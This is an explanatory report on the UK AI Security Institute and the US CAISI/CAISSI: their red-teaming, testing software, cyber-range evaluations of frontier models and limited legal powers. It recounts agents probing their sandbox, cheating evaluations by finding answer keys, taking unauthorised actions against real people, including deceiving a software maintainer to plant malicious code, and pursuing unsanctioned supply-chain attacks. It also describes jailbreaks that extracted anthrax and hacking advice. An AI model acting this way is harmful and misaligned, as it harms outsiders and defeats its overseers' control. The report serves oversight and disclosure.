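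AISI must keep Wren contained while it does this. In April 2026 its engineers put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to find out what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite the engineers' precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. AISI strengthened its security that autumn, after agents in one of its hacking tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

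When the red team finds a weakness, it gives the results to the developer. Davies told *The New York Times* that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have examined how far this process could follow computer security practice, in which a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. A programmer can usually fix a software flaw by correcting the faulty code, but a jailbreak is harder to repair because blocking one attack on Wren may leave many similar ones open.

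AISI decides which of its findings to publish. It released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, so outside security experts could use them almost at once. It shares much of its other research only with certain companies and government agencies. It has good reason to do this, since a full account of a successful attack would help future attackers. But as a result, the public cannot tell whether AISI has found something alarming in a particular model, or whether anyone has dealt with it.

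AISI can also raise concerns with ministers directly. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. They wrote that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. The letter is dated 29 November, and Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

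Members of Parliament have found AISI harder to reach. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's two directors, on 7 September to press for a meeting it had requested in July. It had received no confirmation until that week.

### Inspect

AISI runs many of its tests with Inspect, software it wrote and released in April 2024 for anyone to use and modify. To test Wren with Inspect, a researcher supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for Wren to follow and a rule for marking the answers. The procedure may be a single question, or a long session in which Wren can use tools and respond to what happens. For tasks with one right answer, the software can compare Wren's answer with the correct one. For an open-ended task, such as a plan for an experiment, a second model can do the marking.

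That second model can also make mistakes, so in 2025 AISI published a statistical method for checking how reliable such graders are. AISI has also built other tools around Inspect. A collection released in November 2024 contains dozens of ready-made tests, and a toolkit from August 2025 runs AI agents in sandboxes. Another program stops a test early once the result is precise enough and uses the saved computing power on tasks where the result is still uncertain.

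AISI's newer tools help staff read transcripts, the records of everything a model did during a test. Reading transcripts has become more important because AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations in July 2026. If Wren finds the answer key instead of breaking into the simulated hospital, an automatic marker may record a success. A person who reads the transcript can see that Wren used a different skill from the one being tested.

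Inspect is free, so a university, a company or a smaller government can repeat a test without building the testing software itself. Inspect could also improve disclosure if a regulator required developers to submit their Inspect records with their scores. But it doesn't provide access to unreleased models or versions with reduced safeguards, or staff who know how to draw out a model's best performance. Published tests also become less useful if their answers end up in a model's training data.

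### What the red team has found

*The New York Times* watched four of AISI's experts try to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but eventually gave them a recipe and a list of materials and equipment. The newspaper agreed not to name the model. Davies's team had also recently taken about six hours to break through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice.

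AISI shares such findings with the companies, and Davies believes the companies strengthen their systems as a result. He was describing the usual practice, however, and the article gives no result from a second attack on the OpenAI model, which would help to show whether the repairs work. The evidence supports only the claim that developers act on AISI's findings.

Six hours is close to the seven or more that AISI's experts needed for the tougher of the two models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The two figures come from different subjects, hacking and biology, and perhaps from different standards of success, so they don't show whether safeguards improved between the reports. But they suggest that a small expert team could get past some of the industry's better defences within a day. Most criminals are far less skilled, but they may soon need less skill. In February 2026 AISI published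 an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once somebody has written such software, others may be able to use it without understanding how it works.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. According to The Star, AISI has found major safety gaps in models including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. But AISI often publishes results without naming the model, so its findings are little help to a hospital choosing between two chatbots.

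AISI has also reported on how models behave when nobody is trying to trick them. On 28 September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than the company's earlier models had. AISI named both the model and its developer this time, so its dependence on OpenAI's goodwill did not prevent it from publishing this unflattering result.

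A month later AISI published a test of a safeguard for models that design or analyse proteins. The safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI found that this removed the dangerous abilities without much damage to the useful ones, but that further training might restore the dangerous ones. This weakness matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI can change ChatGPT on its own computers if someone finds a flaw, but no developer can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

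### No legal power to demand a model

The main objection to AISI as a substitute for regulation is that companies can refuse to let it test their models. Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 a committee of MPs raised concerns about press reports that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, despite the promises made at Bletchley Park. The government replied that it would put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also promised to consult on binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models.

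Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI in November 2026. In a report that month, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and the lack of power to restrict or halt their deployment.

Events in September 2026 made the objection much harder to dismiss. In April, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. By September, Anthropic had withheld a newer model, Mythos 5.1, and the Liberal Democrat leader questioned Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could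 withhold new AI models*, described the Opus launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

The explanation, *Politico* reported on 24 September, was that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

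The request had an understandable reason, since whoever first gets a model that can find flaws in widely used software can repair their own systems first. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so the British government had the same need to prepare. The request was also hard to reconcile with an April 2024 agreement in which the American and British institutes committed to testing models jointly and sharing access to them.

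The delay mattered more for models that were not on general sale. When a model is on general sale, AISI can test the version that customers use, though too late to find faults before they do. AISI could not do this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had made it available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

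On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If the report is right, AISI regained access because the administration changed its position. The administration could change it again, since nothing in British law would prevent that.

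The British government has since announced more money and new plans, but it still relies on persuasion. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported in October that ministers intended to change some legislation and create a new incident response. On 30 November Burnham called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. The Prime Minister's Office said that he "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but companies could still decline.

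### Whether cooperation brings closer access

Defenders of the voluntary system reply that companies show a trusted partner more than they would show a regulator. If the law required Wren's developer to hand over a model, its lawyers might supply only what the law listed. A developer that wants AISI's help has a reason to explain how its safeguards work, let its engineers answer questions and point out the parts that worry it. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, opposes turning AISI into a regulator, arguing in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that this would threaten AISI's status as a trusted and independent technical body.

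AISI has some evidence for its position. Its AI control group has attacked the monitors that frontier companies use internally to catch misbehaving models, and ordinary customers never see those monitors. It has also worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, on how attackers could corrupt a model's training data. A law could compel a company to provide a model for inspection, but it would be difficult to compel good joint research.

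Cooperation has given AISI less access than its defenders sometimes suggest. AISI's website refers to "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but not their training data or techniques. AISI would then still need disclosure to learn about the training.

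Britain can have both a laboratory on friendly terms with companies and a legal power to demand their models. The campaign group ControlAI wants AISI itself to become a regulator that can enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute would keep AISI out of enforcement, but it also supports a narrow law on frontier AI and mentions model access among the details the law would have to settle. Parliament could give the power to demand models to a separate regulator and let AISI do the testing. Companies might be a little more guarded with AISI if they knew a regulator could act on its findings, but that seems acceptable in exchange for knowing that the tests will happen.

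A British law would have been of limited use in September 2026. The companies that build most of the leading models are based in the United States or China, which the MPs acknowledge puts them beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but OpenAI might then delay its British launch if the White House made a conflicting request. The condition would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. For such models, AISI needs an agreement with the US government at least as much as it needs an Act of Parliament.

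AISI can always test open-weight models because it can download them without the developer's cooperation. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart assessed the hacking ability of one such model, Kimi K3. That month AISI also found that two other recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If every developer stopped cooperating, AISI could still use open-weight models to measure roughly what the best closed models could do half a year earlier.

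## The UK institute's simulated networks for testing hacking ability

To measure how well a model can hack, AISI tells it to break into a cyber range, a simulated computer network that holds no real data. In April 2026 a model took over AISI's small, weakly defended range for the first time, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By December, two newer models had taken over AISI's hardest range in every attempt they completed.

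### How a range works

AISI began tracking models' hacking ability in 2023 by questioning chatbots. It later used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

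However, each challenge tests only one skill, while a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) also criticises the challenges as unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore started building its own networks.

A range consists of computers, the services running on them and weaknesses, which experts arrange so that each break-in makes the next one possible. To test Wren, the imaginary chatbot, AISI might simulate a hospital with a reception desk, a mail server and a database of patient records. AISI starts its ranges at the point where an attacker already has access to the network, so Wren would begin with control of the receptionist's computer. It might then find a password in a shared folder, use it to get into the mail server, and continue until it controlled the database.

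The Last Ones, the range that Mythos Preview beat in April, simulates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. AISI counts the steps a model completes, so it can compare models that never reach the end. But the steps must be done in order, so a model that gets stuck earns no credit for later steps it might have managed. For this reason, Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower in April was weak evidence about its skill with industrial machinery.

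A run is one attempt at the range. AISI's staff connect the model to the network, instruct it to attack, and leave it to work alone until it takes over the network or uses up its token budget, which was 100 million in April. A model may take a different path each time, so AISI repeats the run and reports how many attempts succeeded and how far the model got on average.

### The first completed attacks

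Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps of The Last Ones over ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks models are increasingly picking up hacking skills as a by-product of getting better at programming and working independently. If AISI is right, developers can't assume a model is bad at hacking just because they never trained it to hack.

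In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, since two sets of ten attempts by the same model could easily differ by that much. The first completion of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence. AISI's April results covered a version that was outdated within about a month.

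AISI had concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The ranges had no security staff or defensive software, and models were not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. Ghanem had described defensive tools as part of AISI's approach to ranges 14 months earlier, so adding them evidently took more than a year. AISI also predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models.

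### Zero Energy

Over the following months AISI made harder ranges, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. SpecterOps had also worked on AISI's earlier ranges. In a leaflet advertising its services, SpecterOps (2026) says it builds its simulated networks to challenge experienced security professionals, not as artificial puzzles for automated testing.

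In the earlier ranges, the designers planted a weak path for the model to find. They planted none in Zero Energy, where they followed many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the network "threat-modelled" in its abstract, which indicates that the designers had also worked out which attacks it was likely to face.

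A success is more impressive when the network has no planted path, but a failure is harder to interpret. If no model had ever broken into Zero Energy, AISI could not have been sure that a way in existed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt. Two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, which shows that there was a way in and Sol had missed it.

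| Model | Range | AISI published | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | December 2026 | None | – | – |
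| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | December 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Both Astra models cost roughly $10 an hour to run, far less than a professional would charge to test a network's defences. Constantin writes that the models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

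GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do the same about one time in twenty. GPT-6 Astra's record also leaves out unfinished runs. This would overstate its success rate if those runs ended because the model was stuck, but not if they ended because a computer crashed. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the difference from Sol.

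Henry de Zoete, who leads AISI, wrote on X that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The best models now succeed every time on Zero Energy, so they differ only in how quickly and cheaply they do it. AISI will need a harder range to find the limits of their ability. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could reliably finish was doubling every 4.7 months, and Zero Energy took slightly longer than that to build. Running the tests is inexpensive. At the median price, all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have cost only about $2,000 in model usage.

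### What the result implies for real networks

Zero Energy differed from a real attack in several ways that helped the models. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, which is appropriate when measuring capability. But AISI cautions in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. A criminal with an ordinary account would first have to get past the safeguards, and then keep OpenAI from noticing for the hours an attack takes.

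Nobody was defending the network either. A good security team might notice strange activity within the first hour and disconnect the machine it came from, while even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took more than five hours. The test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection.

A mistake in setting up the range also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this a "head start" and concludes that the result does not show that anyone could point the public version at a real company and get in. That conclusion would hold even without the error, because AISI's ranges begin with the attacker already inside the network. The error weakens the claim that the models can take over a hardened network from an ordinary starting point. It weakens the comparison between the models less, provided that Sol had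 the same head start.

Even so, the result is stronger evidence about real networks than anything AISI had in April. The models found a way through a network that specialists had tried to secure, and many companies have weaker security. The Korean news report *오픈AI 최신 모델, 홀로 가상 기업망 뚫었다...비용은 단돈 50달러* (정, 2026) quotes the NCSC's assessment that the latest models can break into some corporate networks on their own, given the level of security companies have. The word "some" is fair, because a test on one simulated company can't show how many real ones are vulnerable.

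Attackers did not need such an advanced model in 2026. On 24 November, a week before AISI published its results, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers were using cheap open models, or access to closed ones bought from illegal resellers, to exploit familiar mistakes faster. The agency took a graver tone after the Zero Energy tests. In its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh writes that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

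In July, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027, and its users could remove any safeguards. That forecast is shaky because, as AISI warned, the measurement could not predict whether open-weight models would match the sudden jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

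AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. OpenAI launched the model later that month and said it met the "Critical" threshold for hacking on the company's own scale. AISI published its results about two weeks after the launch, so the public first learned of the danger from the developer. The results independently support OpenAI's rating and add a cost and a running time. All three models that AISI reported on came from OpenAI. AISI expects to test other developers' models on Zero Energy, but until it does, results from that range can't show whether OpenAI's rivals have built anything similar.

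### How the computing budget changes the score

How far a model gets through a range depends on how many tokens AISI lets it use. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached its limit of 100 million tokens, so its average of 22 steps is a lower bound. In earlier work with the security company Irregular, AISI found evidence that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

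In AISI's July 2026 briefing on computing budgets, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the length of hacking tasks one model could handle from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The budget grew twentyfold and task length sixfold. If the relationship is steady between those two points, task length grows roughly as the budget raised to the power 0.6, so each doubling of the budget lengthens the tasks by about half.

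This effect is large compared with the pace of AI progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that task length was doubling every 4.7 months, assuming a limit of 2.5 million tokens. At that rate, a sixfold increase, or about 2.6 doublings, would take a year. Two governments testing the same model, one with 2.5 million tokens and the other with 50 million, could therefore reach estimates of its ability that differ by a year of progress.

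The AI Security Institute found in July that raising the limit also changes how fast the leading models appear to improve. This is probably because newer models make better use of a large budget, so a low limit hides more of their ability than of older models' ability. AISI had already cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February, and the models it tested that spring exceeded even the faster trend. AISI also calls such measures "inexact predictors of performance", because some tasks that people do quickly are hard for AI, while some that people find hard are easy for it.

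On The Last Ones, AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at most 10 million tokens, a tenth of what Mythos Preview could use. Comparing only the final scores would therefore overstate how much more capable the newer model is. AISI's chart plots completed steps against tokens used, so readers can compare the models at 10 million tokens.

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument, based on the April results, that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone keeps paying, defenders have to spend more on finding them than attackers will spend on exploiting them. The argument is sound for finding flaws, and at $168 a run many companies could afford to attack their own networks. But fixing a flaw often costs more than finding it. A hospital that learns of a weakness in its records system may have to replace software that its staff use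 every hour, which it can't do by buying more tokens.

### Deciding when to stop a test

Bigger budgets make every run more expensive, so AISI has to decide how many times to repeat each task. Suppose Wren attempts two tasks ten times each, succeeding every time at the first and five times at the second. A few more attempts at the first task would probably change its estimated success rate very little. For the second, the standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the true rate, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10, or about 16 percentage points. AISI would need about 100 attempts to reduce it to 5 points.

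Running a fixed number of attempts per task wastes computing on some tasks and leaves too little for others. AISI's free tool optstop avoids this by ending a task's attempts early once the estimate is precise or stable enough. An evaluator should choose the stopping rule before seeing any results. Otherwise, a developer could halt a hacking test after an unlucky streak of failures and publish a score that made the model look safer than it was.

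Tests that use Optstop still need a generous token budget for each run. A thousand runs with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each would measure very precisely what a model can do within that limit, but would miss most of the longer tasks it could finish with 50 million. Because a narrow margin of error can make a weak test look thorough, an official reading a developer's report should ask about the token limit on each run as well as the number of runs.

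### When the test causes harm

On 4 August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in what it called a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, reports that the agents ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models, in permissive tests that involved real outside systems. These 19 actions are separate from the 19 cases that OpenAI published about its own agents and from Anthropic's four disclosed incidents.

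In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. It invented online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, stresses that nobody had told the agent to deceive people. Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier disclosures had involved models breaking into computers, and Alspach found the attempt to manipulate a person a troubling new element.

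AISI had been studying related risks for months. In March it released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the closed environments meant to contain them, and in early July it described using frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. Such checks are designed to find weaknesses in containment, so they help less if testers give an agent a connection to the outside world for legitimate reasons and the agent misuses it.

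Testers have legitimate reasons to give an agent internet access. An agent that can look up documentation and download tools will usually perform better than one that can't, and a real attacker would let it do both. If AISI cuts every connection, it protects outsiders but may underestimate the model's ability. Longer runs make the problem worse, because each extra hour gives an agent another chance to do something unexpected and gives staff more to read. GPT-6 Astra typically worked for more than 42 hours on Zero Energy.

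The incident revealed a problem with the models as well as with AISI's precautions. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* presents it as part of a growing problem of control. On 23 October the AI Security Institute published an examination of why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during the incident. It called this an alignment failure, meaning that the model had acted against the intentions of the people using it. A better-isolated test would have protected the public, but it might have kept AISI from finding out that the model would do this.

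A simulation can show the same tendency without putting anyone at risk. In September, AISI found in such simulations that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model may be more willing to attack without permission, or better at completing an attack once it starts. Simulations are also limited because a model that detects that the setting is fake may behave differently in a real one.

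On 1 October AISI described recent security changes to its evaluations and acknowledged that work remained. That month it released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did, pick out the parts that need a closer look and check their interpretation against the transcript. Faster review would help most during a test, when staff could still stop the agent.

GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy began about six weeks after the security update. AISI was then trying to contain a model that could break into a network secured by specialists, so the environment around the range had to be more secure than the range itself. AISI's staff can watch the model and switch it off, which Zero Energy's simulated company could not do.

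## The US testing centre: CAISI, now CAISSI

AISI's US counterpart is a much smaller centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Five leading developers have agreed to let it test their models before release. The centre has had three names since 2023 and lost two directors in 2026. In June 2026, the Trump administration told it to stop publishing its findings.

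### Three names

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). On 3 June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

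The institute's work changed little when it was renamed. MeriTalk later wrote that the institute had aimed to lead American efforts on AI safety and trust, partly by evaluating advanced models. As CAISI, it continued to evaluate models and serve as the industry's main contact in government, and FedScoop described its primary role as "more or less the same".

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. The centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by 28 October, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called it "recently renamed".

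NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate. The centre helps write security guidelines and voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, searches adversaries' systems for backdoors and covert foreign influence, and works with defence and intelligence agencies on test methods. The mandate does not give it the power to demand a model, delay a release or punish a false report.

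The centre must also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". This duty can conflict with its testing work, because publicly reporting a serious fault in an American model would give foreign regulators a reason to act against the company, and CAISSI is supposed to discourage such action.

### Money, staff and directors

For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress gave NIST up to $10 million to set up the institute while cutting NIST's overall budget by nearly 12 per cent, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute*. Representatives Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, asked for another $10 million but did not get it.

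In July 2024 the institute received $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology improvements at federal agencies. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) calls the money an investment, and Stevens called it a one-time grant. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (summer 2026) describes a $10 million loan from the same fund, split across two years. The amounts match, so this is probably the same award. If it is a loan, the centre will have to find the money to repay it.

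Congress again set aside up to $10 million for the centre for the 2026 fiscal year, out of $1.85 billion for NIST, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. Transformer adds half of the loan to get about $15 million for the year, and so puts AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's. The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts it at about eight times because it counts only the $10 million appropriation.

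AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, according to Transformer. If AISI employs about 100 people in total, as The Star reported in May, the American centre has at most 33, though it could be somewhat larger if the 100 are only AISI's researchers. The American centre does have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, which aims to get models to act as people intend.

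The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The government had earlier declared the company a supply-chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting director of the centre, which still had no permanent director in November.

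This matters more than it would at an agency with legal powers, because neither the companies nor the rest of the government has to act on the centre's findings. The centre depends on a director who can persuade them, but Raman has the whole of NIST to run.

### What companies supply

The centre made its first voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The parties later renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. In May 2026 a spokesperson said the agreements were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On 5 May CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

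If the developer of Wren, the imaginary chatbot, signed such an agreement, CAISI could test Wren before and after its release and do related research with the company. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they share their views through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

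The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which is useful when the test itself contains secrets, for example about weapons or the weaknesses of government networks. But any improvements to the product are voluntary, so Wren's developer could read CAISI's findings and change nothing.

NIST said in the same announcement that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Fewer than 40 models may have been tested before release, because the total may also include the assessments after release and other research that the announcement had just described, and several evaluations may concern one model. The depth of the evaluations is also unclear from the total, since an afternoon of multiple-choice questions and a month of simulated break-ins could each count as one. AISI's figure of more than 30 by December 2025 counts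 systems, so the two totals cannot be used to judge which body did more.

The effect of these evaluations is unclear. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered but none that CAISI discovered. CAISI may have found faults that had to stay secret, or found fewer because it has fewer people. Its tests also seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to restrict Mythos and Fable that summer, which Transformer attributes to a contest among officials and business leaders with better access to the president.

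Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

### Testing a Chinese model

CAISI needs no agreement to test an open-weight model. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released one such model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how staff ran the model on their own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set it up correctly. They compared it with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and three American ones. For the capability tests, they used versions of the American models without the usual external filters but with the refusals that the companies had trained into them. CAISI ran nine capability tests, and the table gives the results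 of five.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4% | – | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3% | 32% (estimated) | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
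| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in public software | 75.3% | 73.6% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Causing a crash earns some credit, and running the attacker's own code earns more. GLM-5.2 scored a little over a third as high as Mythos Preview.

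The gap between the models' scores depends heavily on the test. On the science questions, all five models scored within about five percentage points of one another. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as the best American models. The science questions are public, so they may have been in the models' training data, and they may have become too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. CAISI wrote PortBench and has kept it private.

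Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private software test, it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai was summarising standard public tests, so it may not have invented anything, but a customer who relied on its summary would have expected too much. The company had published no results on hacking or safeguards. CAISI corrected the coding claim and supplied the missing results within about three weeks of the model's release.

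To combine many tests into one number, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

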